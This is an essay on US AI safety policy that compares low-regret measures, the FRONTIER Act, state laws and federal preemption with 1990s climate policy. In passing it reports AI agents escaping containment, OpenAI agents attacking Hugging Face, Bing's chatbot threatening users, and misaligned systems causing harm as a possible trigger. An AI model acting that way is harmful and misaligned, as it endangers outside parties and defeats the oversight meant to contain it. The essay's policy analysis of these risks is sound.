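The right-hand column is partly a matter of judgement, though the institute makes several of these points itself. The pathogen system is the proposal most like efficient lighting. The guidelines and the talks with China would be worth little if automated research turned out to be harmless, but they would also cost little. In his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who signed the letter, valued the recommendations mainly for giving governments more options (Clark, 2026).

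Verification is an intermediate case. The institute reports that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it, and that an ideal cluster of chips for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. It argues that if governments cannot check each other's data centres, an agreement to pace AI would have to rely on mass inspections or shutting facilities down, and pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing it". Companies could also use the tools to prove to one another that they had not trained models on dangerous virology data, but few people would pay for them for that reason alone.

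Export controls are the hardest to call low-regret. They cost American chip companies sales, although the institute replies that chips are scarce, so every one sold to China is one fewer for American users. It estimates that American companies have about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones and are about eight months ahead, and that tighter controls and other measures might extend the lead to over two years. A longer lead would let American companies move computing power from automated research to safety. A reader of the first blog post objected that extending the lead could mean speeding up the work that pacing is meant to restrain. The institute's case holds only if the leading companies use the extra time for safety, which export controls don't require.

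Some policy in this area is already being made, for other reasons. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres, one of the gaps the institute had listed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Both leaders were concerned about China's access to American technology.

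### What companies would have to disclose

The institute wants companies to publish five kinds of information: how AI progress works in general, how well AI systems perform research tasks, how far each company has automated its own research, how it manages the risks and what incidents it has had, and the documents describing how its models should behave.

It recommends legal requirements only for the last two. For the other three, it says "we do not recommend legal mandates" and would rely instead on employees persuading their managers and on industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies founded. It cites as precedents OpenAI's detailed account of its GPT-3 model in 2020 and the results on training that Google published in 2022.

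This is the weakest part of the report. The institute argues that worries about commercial secrecy are manageable and that each company's use of automated research is of "extraordinary public interest". Both points support a legal requirement as much as a voluntary norm. The institute probably prefers the norm because of the fifth criterion, the fear that others could misuse a regulator. But the thresholds for pacing would depend on this information, and companies published their methods freely when much less money was at stake.

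### Other arguments for measures that suit several futures

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with the backing of about thirty governments, described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Low-regret measures are one way to ease the dilemma, because adopting them by mistake does little damage, but policymakers still face it when they consider expensive measures.

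*Radical Optionality* (April 2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who work on AI law, takes its title from the idea of keeping choices open. An option is the ability, but not the duty, to do something later, and it usually costs something to acquire. A government whose officials cannot understand advanced AI systems, or have no legal right to information about them, cannot simply decide to act on the day it needs to. On this reasoning, expertise and legal authority are worth paying for even if nobody ever uses them, just as a fire brigade is worth funding even if there is never a fire.

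Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argues for "robust" interventions, meaning ones that make sense under very different forecasts of where AI is heading. He had already given an example in October 2024, in a *Time* article he wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is much more alarmed about the technology. They agreed that companies should disclose more about their most advanced systems and that the law should protect whistleblowers. When people who disagree about the danger support the same measure, that is decent evidence that the measure is robust.

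The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed some of the same measures from a sceptical starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they reject policies built around controlling a superintelligence. They recommend resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. Some of their proposals, including incident reporting, early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help whatever AI turns out to be.

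They also acknowledge that another group of measures, such as openly releasing AI models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The same measure can therefore be low-regret under one forecast and a serious mistake under another. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust efforts to keep AI in a few hands, while the Institute for Progress devotes an area to denying chips and models to China. There is agreement on transparency and incident reporting, but not on export controls.

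### People who want more now

The strongest alternative is a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it.

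The lawmakers behind the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois want pacing to begin without waiting for a threshold. In a joint statement of 3 September 2026, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked the AI companies to set up a mutually agreed framework immediately and keep it in place until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. This puts the burden of proof on showing that full-speed research is safe, whereas the Institute for Progress would slow research once somebody shows that it is too dangerous.

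Others have proposed halting data centres. The institute counted fourteen states considering moratoria, as well as proposals from several senators. New York had paused permits for the largest new facilities. Many supporters worry about having a data centre near their homes, so these proposals are only partly about AI risk. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, asked for more targeted measures: mandatory incident reports, liability rules, and government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

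### What the White House has done

President Trump's administration has mostly chosen voluntary measures. In early June 2026 he signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported the same week that the White House was sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. The administration has made exceptions when alarmed. For example, the Institute for Progress mentions government restrictions on the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

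On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. The accord is voluntary, as Green Lights was, but lighting upgrades paid for themselves, while a safety control may only slow a company down.

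### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models they use only internally. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. SB 315 aims to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models.

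Neither California's law nor New York's requires companies to disclose anything specific about automated research. According to the Institute for Progress, neither law would have required OpenAI to report the July attack on outside companies.

Other states have found it harder to pass such laws. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower rights. It passed a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

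### The FRONTIER Act

The most important federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, all of whom would have to report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a risk framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would need continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation.

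Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes well beyond any low-regret measure. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly a risk that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary makes a new finding. The act also makes this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds.

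Assessors would have to apply the ordinary cost-benefit test, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. The Institute for Progress supported the bill's transparency and reporting provisions and treated the bill's broader powers as outside the scope of its report.

### Which measures would override state rules

Preemption, in which a federal rule bars states from setting their own, has been in dispute throughout this period. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Several narrower attempts at preemption have followed.

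| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | State rules affected |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, section 121 | House discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | "New substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, with no end date |
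| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Summary released on 19 November, but no full text | Only laws less protective than the act |
| Executive Order 14365 | Signed in December 2025 | Overrides none itself, but directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholds some broadband funds |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Proposed in July 2026 | Laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, where they conflict with federal regulation |

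eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* gives the wording of section 121, and lawyers have read it differently from some reporters. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that it could preempt the three state frontier laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would not. DLA Piper's reading is more convincing, because the three laws impose duties on developers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that states could no longer be stricter than Washington.

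The FRONTIER Act as introduced leaves less doubt about which state laws it would preempt. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the preemption clause. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas the clause preempts.

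The clause would block more state rules than the federal duties would replace. Only frontier developers would have to report incidents to the federal government, but states could not require any AI developer to report safety incidents involving any AI model. A company below the threshold might then not have to report incidents to anyone.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has a much broader AI bill that covers copyright and the government's own use of AI, among other subjects, and also includes a preemption section (Office of Sen. Blackburn).

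Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot sensibly follow dozens of different rulebooks, and the sponsors said they wanted a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork (Office of Rep. Obernolte). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). But 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze, and Fiefia told a Washington panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

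After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would adopt "floor preemption", which overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, which may go further than the Institute for Progress was willing to recommend. H.R. 9925 lapses when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, so Trahan will have to introduce her version as a new bill, and Trump could veto it.

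## Whether low-regret AI measures could become the most that is done

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress did not suggest that the government should stop at their 23 measures. James Baker did not suggest stopping at his three steps in January 1989 either, but fifteen months later the White House was using a similar list to answer calls for a target. In climate policy, and in experiments about it, the least that a government should do became the most in at least five ways:

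1. Officials choose measures by a rule that excludes anything costly if the danger is absent, as the Bush administration did in its December 1992 plan.
2. Officials point to small steps as proof that they are acting, as the White House did after the Noordwijk conference.
3. Support for stronger steps falls away once a small step is on offer, as support for a carbon tax did in the 2019 experiments.
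4. A law forbids stricter rules. In 1987 Congress set national efficiency standards for appliances and barred states from exceeding them without federal permission.
5. Nobody states in advance what would justify going further. Clinton promised to adjust his 1993 plan if it fell short, but did not say what he would do.

### The third criterion and the 1991 test

The institute's third criterion asks for low costs or clear benefits even if the danger never appears, so it admits cheap measures that the 1991 test, B ≥ C, would reject. Write L for the largest net cost that still counts as low, and the criterion becomes roughly:

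B + L ≥ C

The ordinary cost-benefit test is B + E ≥ C, where E is the expected benefit of avoiding the danger. The institute replaces E with a fixed allowance, L. This is better than the ceiling rule, which replaces E with zero, because it makes room for guidelines on risk, talks with China and most of the research on verification, all of which would probably fail the 1991 test. But L, like zero, does not grow with the danger unless somebody decides that "low" now means a larger amount.

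Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and that slowing automated research for a year would cost $100 billion. The $84 million a year that the institute wants for CAISI, the government's AI testing body, would be worth spending if it cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 12,000. The slowdown would be worth it if it cut that chance by ten percentage points. Somebody who used only the third criterion would fund CAISI and refuse the slowdown, however large the danger became. Anyone who puts the yearly chance at 1 per cent would also refuse the slowdown under the ordinary test, so the criterion would not change their decision.

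The institute applies its criteria to "near-term policies" and discusses pacing separately, so it treats low-regret measures as the minimum to be done. The risk is that others will borrow the criteria and drop the words "near-term", much as Bush quoted Baker's speech without its warning about delay.

### Small steps as proof of action

The White House accord of September 2026 is the nearest AI equivalent of the Noordwijk statement. Its signers wrote that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, argues that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The signers used "will" only to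 promise to meet regularly and set standards. Trump nevertheless told the public that "we're going to have it be nice and safe". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to the large companies, argues that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the accord resembles the 1992 climate plan, in which officials listed activities already under way. The commentary probably overstates this, since commissioning an outside evaluation is a smaller commitment than submitting to an independent auditor.

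The commentary also points out that several signers had asked for more that same month. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace and for outside evaluators inside the companies. The European governments that wanted a climate target in 1989 were free to criticize the American list, but the AI companies signed theirs, which will make it harder for them to say that it falls short.

The 23 recommendations could serve the same purpose if a government adopted only some of them. Seven concern the American lead over China, and two of those would have Congress expand the electricity supply and make data centres easier to build. A government could take the measures that industry already wants, leave out verification and risk thresholds, and still claim to be following a low-regret programme. That would speed up AI development without creating any means of slowing it down.

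### Whether support for stronger steps falls away

AI companies' positions on regulation have changed a good deal. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, they spent 2023 describing themselves as "pro-regulation". Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that regulation was "essential", and within fifteen months he was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. In between, companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration.

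That sequence looks like displacement, with a small step followed by opposition to a larger one. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, instead thinks the companies were following a shift in political power towards deregulation. Later events fit that explanation better. If small measures had weakened support for larger ones, support should have kept falling as the small measures accumulated. But by September 2026 OpenAI had dropped its opposition to California safety bills, according to AI Central, although the voluntary measures were still in place.

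The public's response is harder to judge. The 2019 experiments suggest that people stop supporting a stronger policy when they overestimate what a weak one will do. Few voters know what the internal verification teams described in the accord can achieve, so they could make the same mistake about AI. But most Americans in a Gallup poll cited by Fist and colleagues opposed an AI data centre in their area, and the modest measures of the past two years have not stopped states from considering moratoria.

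### Laws that forbid stricter ones

The federal climate programmes of the 1990s left states free to limit emissions themselves, and California did so in 2006. The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from setting their own rules on much of AI safety, with no end date. Of the five ways a minimum can become a maximum, preemption is the only one that is a greater danger for AI policy than it was for climate policy.

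Supporters reasonably reply that a strict federal law that overrides the states may give more protection than a few state laws and nothing elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would let the secretary of commerce suspend a dangerous model. But Congress rarely revisits a subject once it has legislated. If the federal rules turned out to be too weak in 2030, states would not have been allowed to try stricter ones and show that they can work, as they normally would.

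The accord could lead to the same result less directly. The signers acknowledged that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" eventually. AI Central worries that the six companies would then have written rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. If Congress also barred the states from adding to those rules, the accord's voluntary minimum would become the most that the law required.

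### Measures that build the means for later limits

Fist and colleagues have a good answer to this. Much of their programme consists of tools for setting limits later, whereas lighting upgrades did little to make a carbon limit easier to adopt. They argue that their preferred kind of pacing would be impossible without preparation. Governments usually refuse agreements they cannot check, and the institute's model for verification is Project Vela, in which the Pentagon's research agency developed ways to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Clark compares the present situation to driving a car with an accelerator but no brake, and sees the 23 measures as a way to build a brake.

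Risk thresholds are the other half of the answer. The institute wants CAISI to work out in advance which results would call for a response, and Fist and colleagues give some examples while stressing that they are not proposals:

- an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method;
- one that can design and make an effective biological weapon for less than a set sum, using equipment anybody can buy;
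- one or more incidents in which a misaligned system causes a set amount of harm;
- AI models that improve faster than a set rate.

The examples about encryption, weapons and harm describe a danger that has already arrived, and only a limit on the rate of improvement would give advance warning.

Crossing a threshold would also have a fairly weak effect. The Institute for Progress says it would "trigger consideration of efforts" to move people and computing power away from automated research. The institute adds that companies and officials need not follow the guidelines to the letter, since they are mainly useful as an exercise in planning for the day after a sudden jump in capabilities. That is more than the Bush administration ever offered, but a government could see every threshold crossed, consider the matter and do nothing.

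American climate policy shows that governments can build tools and leave them unused. In 1992 Congress ordered an emissions inventory and a register of reductions, both of which would have been useful for enforcing a limit on emissions. The inventory showed that emissions had risen, but no limit followed.

Better verification tools may not lead steadily towards agreement. Clark summarises *Racing to Ruin*, an analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia of two companies competing to develop a technology that might destroy both their businesses. When the companies have little trust in each other, they race until disaster comes. With moderate trust, faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a sensible rival will see it and stop too, but it also reduces what a company loses by waiting for its rival to stop. As monitoring improves, the temptation to wait can at first destroy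 an agreement to stop early, before monitoring becomes fast enough to restore it. The model of two imaginary companies is far removed from OpenAI and its competitors, and further still from the United States and China, but it suggests that a partly built verification system may not provide a proportionate share of the benefits of a complete one.

Fist and colleagues note that if society were better at withstanding AI-driven attacks, the threshold at which pacing becomes necessary would be further away. This is correct, and it resembles Manne and Richels' finding that successful research reduces the need for early emissions cuts. But anybody who dislikes pacing could always use the same point to argue for moving the threshold. To resist that, the government would need to measure how much the institute's spending had improved resilience.

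### Four questions for four cases

A programme is less likely to become the most that is done if its proposers state what they have left out and what would lead them to do more. The table compares three proposals and the accord on those two questions and two others.

| Case | What is left out? | What would trigger more? | Who decides? | Are stricter rules forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 23 recommendations | Any slowing of research now, and legal duties to disclose how far companies have automated it | Crossing risk thresholds that CAISI has yet to write, which would lead to "consideration" | Elected leaders, advised by CAISI | No |
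| *Radical Optionality* | Rules that would burden AI companies much in the short term | It becoming "clear that regulation is needed" | Governments, with new legal powers | No |
| White House accord | Legal duties, deadlines, penalties and named auditors | Nothing stated | The companies, at their own meetings | No |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | A general slowing of research, and any danger short of an imminent catastrophe | A finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary of commerce | Yes, for state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |

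The FRONTIER Act gives the most definite answers and is the only case that forbids stricter rules. The secretary could use its emergency power to stop a particular model that was about to cause a disaster, but not on the grounds that research in general was moving too fast.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, leave a later government to judge when to regulate. They ask for mandatory testing powers, secure channels for information, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and they expect the cost to fall almost entirely on taxpayers rather than companies. They are right that nobody can specify today everything that should count as a reason to regulate. But leaving the standard undefined caused the trouble with Sununu, who promised to act on clear data and never described what those data would be. Optimists and pessimists can agree to build the same capacity,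 as Winter and Bullock hope, and still disagree about when to use it.

They also write that, because the stakes are as high as those of the Industrial Revolution, virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly would justify its cost. Taken literally, that would support costly restrictions as readily as cheap preparation, yet they stop at preparation. Their reason must be that premature restrictions might make the odds worse, and most of their case depends on whether that is true.

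### Who has compared AI with climate policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the comparison directly in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They print three quotations with the subject removed and ask the reader to guess which concern AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, and another from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. The third is Fred Singer's 1990 statement that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time", which he repeated the next year in the Cosmos article with Revelle.

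The resemblance is striking, but it proves little about who is right, because people can ask for more evidence either to stall or because they need it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that advocates of "evidence-based" AI policy are a varied group and warn against judging them by isolated quotations.

Their argument about where the evidence comes from is stronger. AI companies hold most of it and publish selectively. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, because a court might read the document. Nobody controlled the climate data in this way. Scientists measured carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa without needing coal companies' approval, and the better evidence that the Marshall Institute promised within a few years was to come from public research. A government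 that waits for evidence about automated AI research may depend on companies to volunteer it.

They therefore distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing knowledge. In February 2025 they listed fifteen such measures and judged that the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute.

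This amounts to a low-regret programme with legal force. It would require much of the information that the Institute for Progress would only encourage companies to share. Casper and colleagues also have an answer to the objection Enzi made when he called the 1992 treaty the nose of the camel. They argue that if process rules lead to stricter ones, it will be because the information from the process rules persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. Enzi might have answered that rules can also become stricter because officials come to like their powers.

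*Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the energy and environment magazine *Resources*, makes a rougher comparison, calling AI "climate change on steroids". Both risks are global, possibly irreversible and perhaps catastrophic, and the article borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument that such risks justify strong policy even when the worst case is unlikely. It also notes that many sensible climate policies, including carbon prices, remain unused, and asks whether the same will happen to AI policy.

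Some of the people whom Casper and colleagues criticise would reject the comparison with climate. In a passage the paper quotes, *AI Snake Oil*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, says of the risk from very advanced AI that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". In 1991 even sceptics could put a number on the likely warming, and the main dispute was whether it would be closer to one degree or four. AI has no equivalent figure that both sides would accept. This is a serious objection to calculating E, but as with the climate, refusing to estimate it has the same effect as estimating it at zero. The people closest to the low-regret proposals mostly compare AI with nuclear arms control.

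### Where the two cases differ

The largest difference between climate change and AI is speed. Emissions rose by about a seventh in a decade, and the worst effects of warming are still mostly in the future. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI systems' abilities double every seven months in software and every five in hacking. Winter and Bullock point out that a government needs years to build an agency that understands the technology, so a decade spent on small steps, as in the 1990s, could use up all the time available. But fast progress also produces evidence quickly. The IPCC took thirty years to narrow its estimate of warming, whereas new AI models appear every few months and outsiders can test many of them. Waiting for more evidence is easier to defend when the evidence might arrive within months, provided that somebody has decided beforehand what to do with it.

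AI has also produced visible incidents. By August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute had announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work. Investigators could trace the July attack on Hugging Face to particular OpenAI agents, whereas nobody could prove that greenhouse gases had caused the drought of 1988. In that respect AI resembles ozone depletion, where a visible hole over the Antarctic helped to end years of delay.

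Events have already changed the administration's position once. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order in January 2025. Then Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking, and in June 2026 Trump signed his own order on reviewing new models. Disagreement among officials about how to balance oversight and innovation had delayed the signing by some days (Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Newsday). The new reviews are voluntary, so alarm has so far led to quick action but not to binding rules.

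Some AI developers have asked for the means to slow down, which no coal company did. The affected companies were probably the strongest source of opposition to climate limits, and the developers' request removes that opposition from AI policy, or at least divides it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors, according to AI Central. He may be partly right, but DuPont also expected to sell substitutes when it supported limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol still worked. A better reason for caution is how quickly these AI developers changed their minds between 2023 and 2024.

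In the climate debate, everyone could compare a country's emissions with their 1990 level, so by 1997 the Clinton administration had to admit that it would miss its goal. AI policy has no agreed number whose rise would show that low-regret measures had failed. Researchers do not even agree on whether AI progress has sped up. The institute's proposed disclosures would help settle such disputes, but they include the three kinds that it wants to keep voluntary. Casper and colleagues warn that when disclosure is voluntary, companies tend to reveal whatever flatters them.

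Finally, a premature rule may do more harm in AI than in climate policy. A carbon tax adopted too early mostly costs money, and a legislature can lower it. Winter and Bullock fear that hasty AI rules would lock bad definitions into law, push development to countries with less oversight and delay useful inventions. The institute adds that a small group of companies could capture a new regulator. These are good reasons to be slower with limits on AI than with a $5 carbon tax, but they apply much less to reporting duties and not at all to removing a ban on stricter state rules.

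### Triggers, expiry dates and reviews

The most direct way to keep minimum measures from becoming the most that is done is a trigger, a threshold agreed in advance that would require stronger ones. The institute argues that much of the disagreement about pacing comes from different forecasts, so people who disagree may still be able to agree on a threshold. Somebody who thinks that AI research will never be fully automated expects to lose nothing by promising to slow it down if it is. Such an agreement is easiest to reach now and will be harder to keep as the threshold approaches, because the companies will have more to lose and the sceptics will have found out that they were wrong.

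The right threshold depends on how long the response will take. Suppose a danger begins when AI systems can complete tasks of a certain length, and that this length doubles every seven months. To have a year's warning, officials would need to set the threshold at less than a third of the dangerous level. Two years' warning would require less than a tenth. If the length doubles every three months, as METR's recent figures suggest, even one year's warning requires a threshold at a sixteenth of the dangerous level. When AI systems reach a threshold that low, it will look absurdly cautious, and companies will object to it.

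Measurement is another weakness. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Ren and others, which found that many tests meant to measure whether AI systems are safe mostly reflected how capable they were in general. A trigger tied to a poor test will go off for the wrong reasons, or fail to go off. Officials can deal with this by keeping discretion, but that also lets them decline to act. George W. Bush's 2002 climate plan made further action depend on both a missed goal and "sound science", and no such action followed. A middle course would be a temporary limit that takes effect automatically and lapses unless officials confirm it within, say, 45 days, the longest a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last. Those who want the limit to continue would then have to act, but only after the research had already slowed. There would also be some costly false alarms.

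The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. An article in JOLT Digest, published by Harvard's law and technology journal, argues for putting expiry dates on regulations, so that old rules lapse unless legislators renew them. Its example is the rule that American truck drivers must put out warning triangles to make a stopped truck more visible. A driverless truck might have to carry a person just to do this. Rules about AI will probably become outdated faster than that one.

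But an expiry date on a protective rule makes it as fragile as the voluntary climate programmes were, since opponents need only prevent a vote to renew it. An expiry date is better suited to a ban on stricter rules, such as the three-year ban in the Great American AI Act. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, though, it would grow about 35-fold in three years, so what legislators knew when they passed even a ban that short would be out of date before it expired. Congress could also extend the ban, and companies would by then have had three years to get used to it.

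Reviews alone are the weakest remedy. Clinton's officials promised one every two years, but no further action followed when the forecasts failed. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to meet regularly, which amounts to reviewing themselves. A review is more useful if the law requires officials to publish their reasons for not going further, because that gives critics something definite to dispute and leaves a record if the danger proves real.

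The choice of reviewer also matters. The institute would have CAISI set the thresholds and also let it place staff inside AI companies, advise their managers and sign contracts to support their safety research. Staff working that closely with the companies would be the first to know that a threshold had been crossed, but they would also have reasons to avoid a quarrel with the people they depend on for access.
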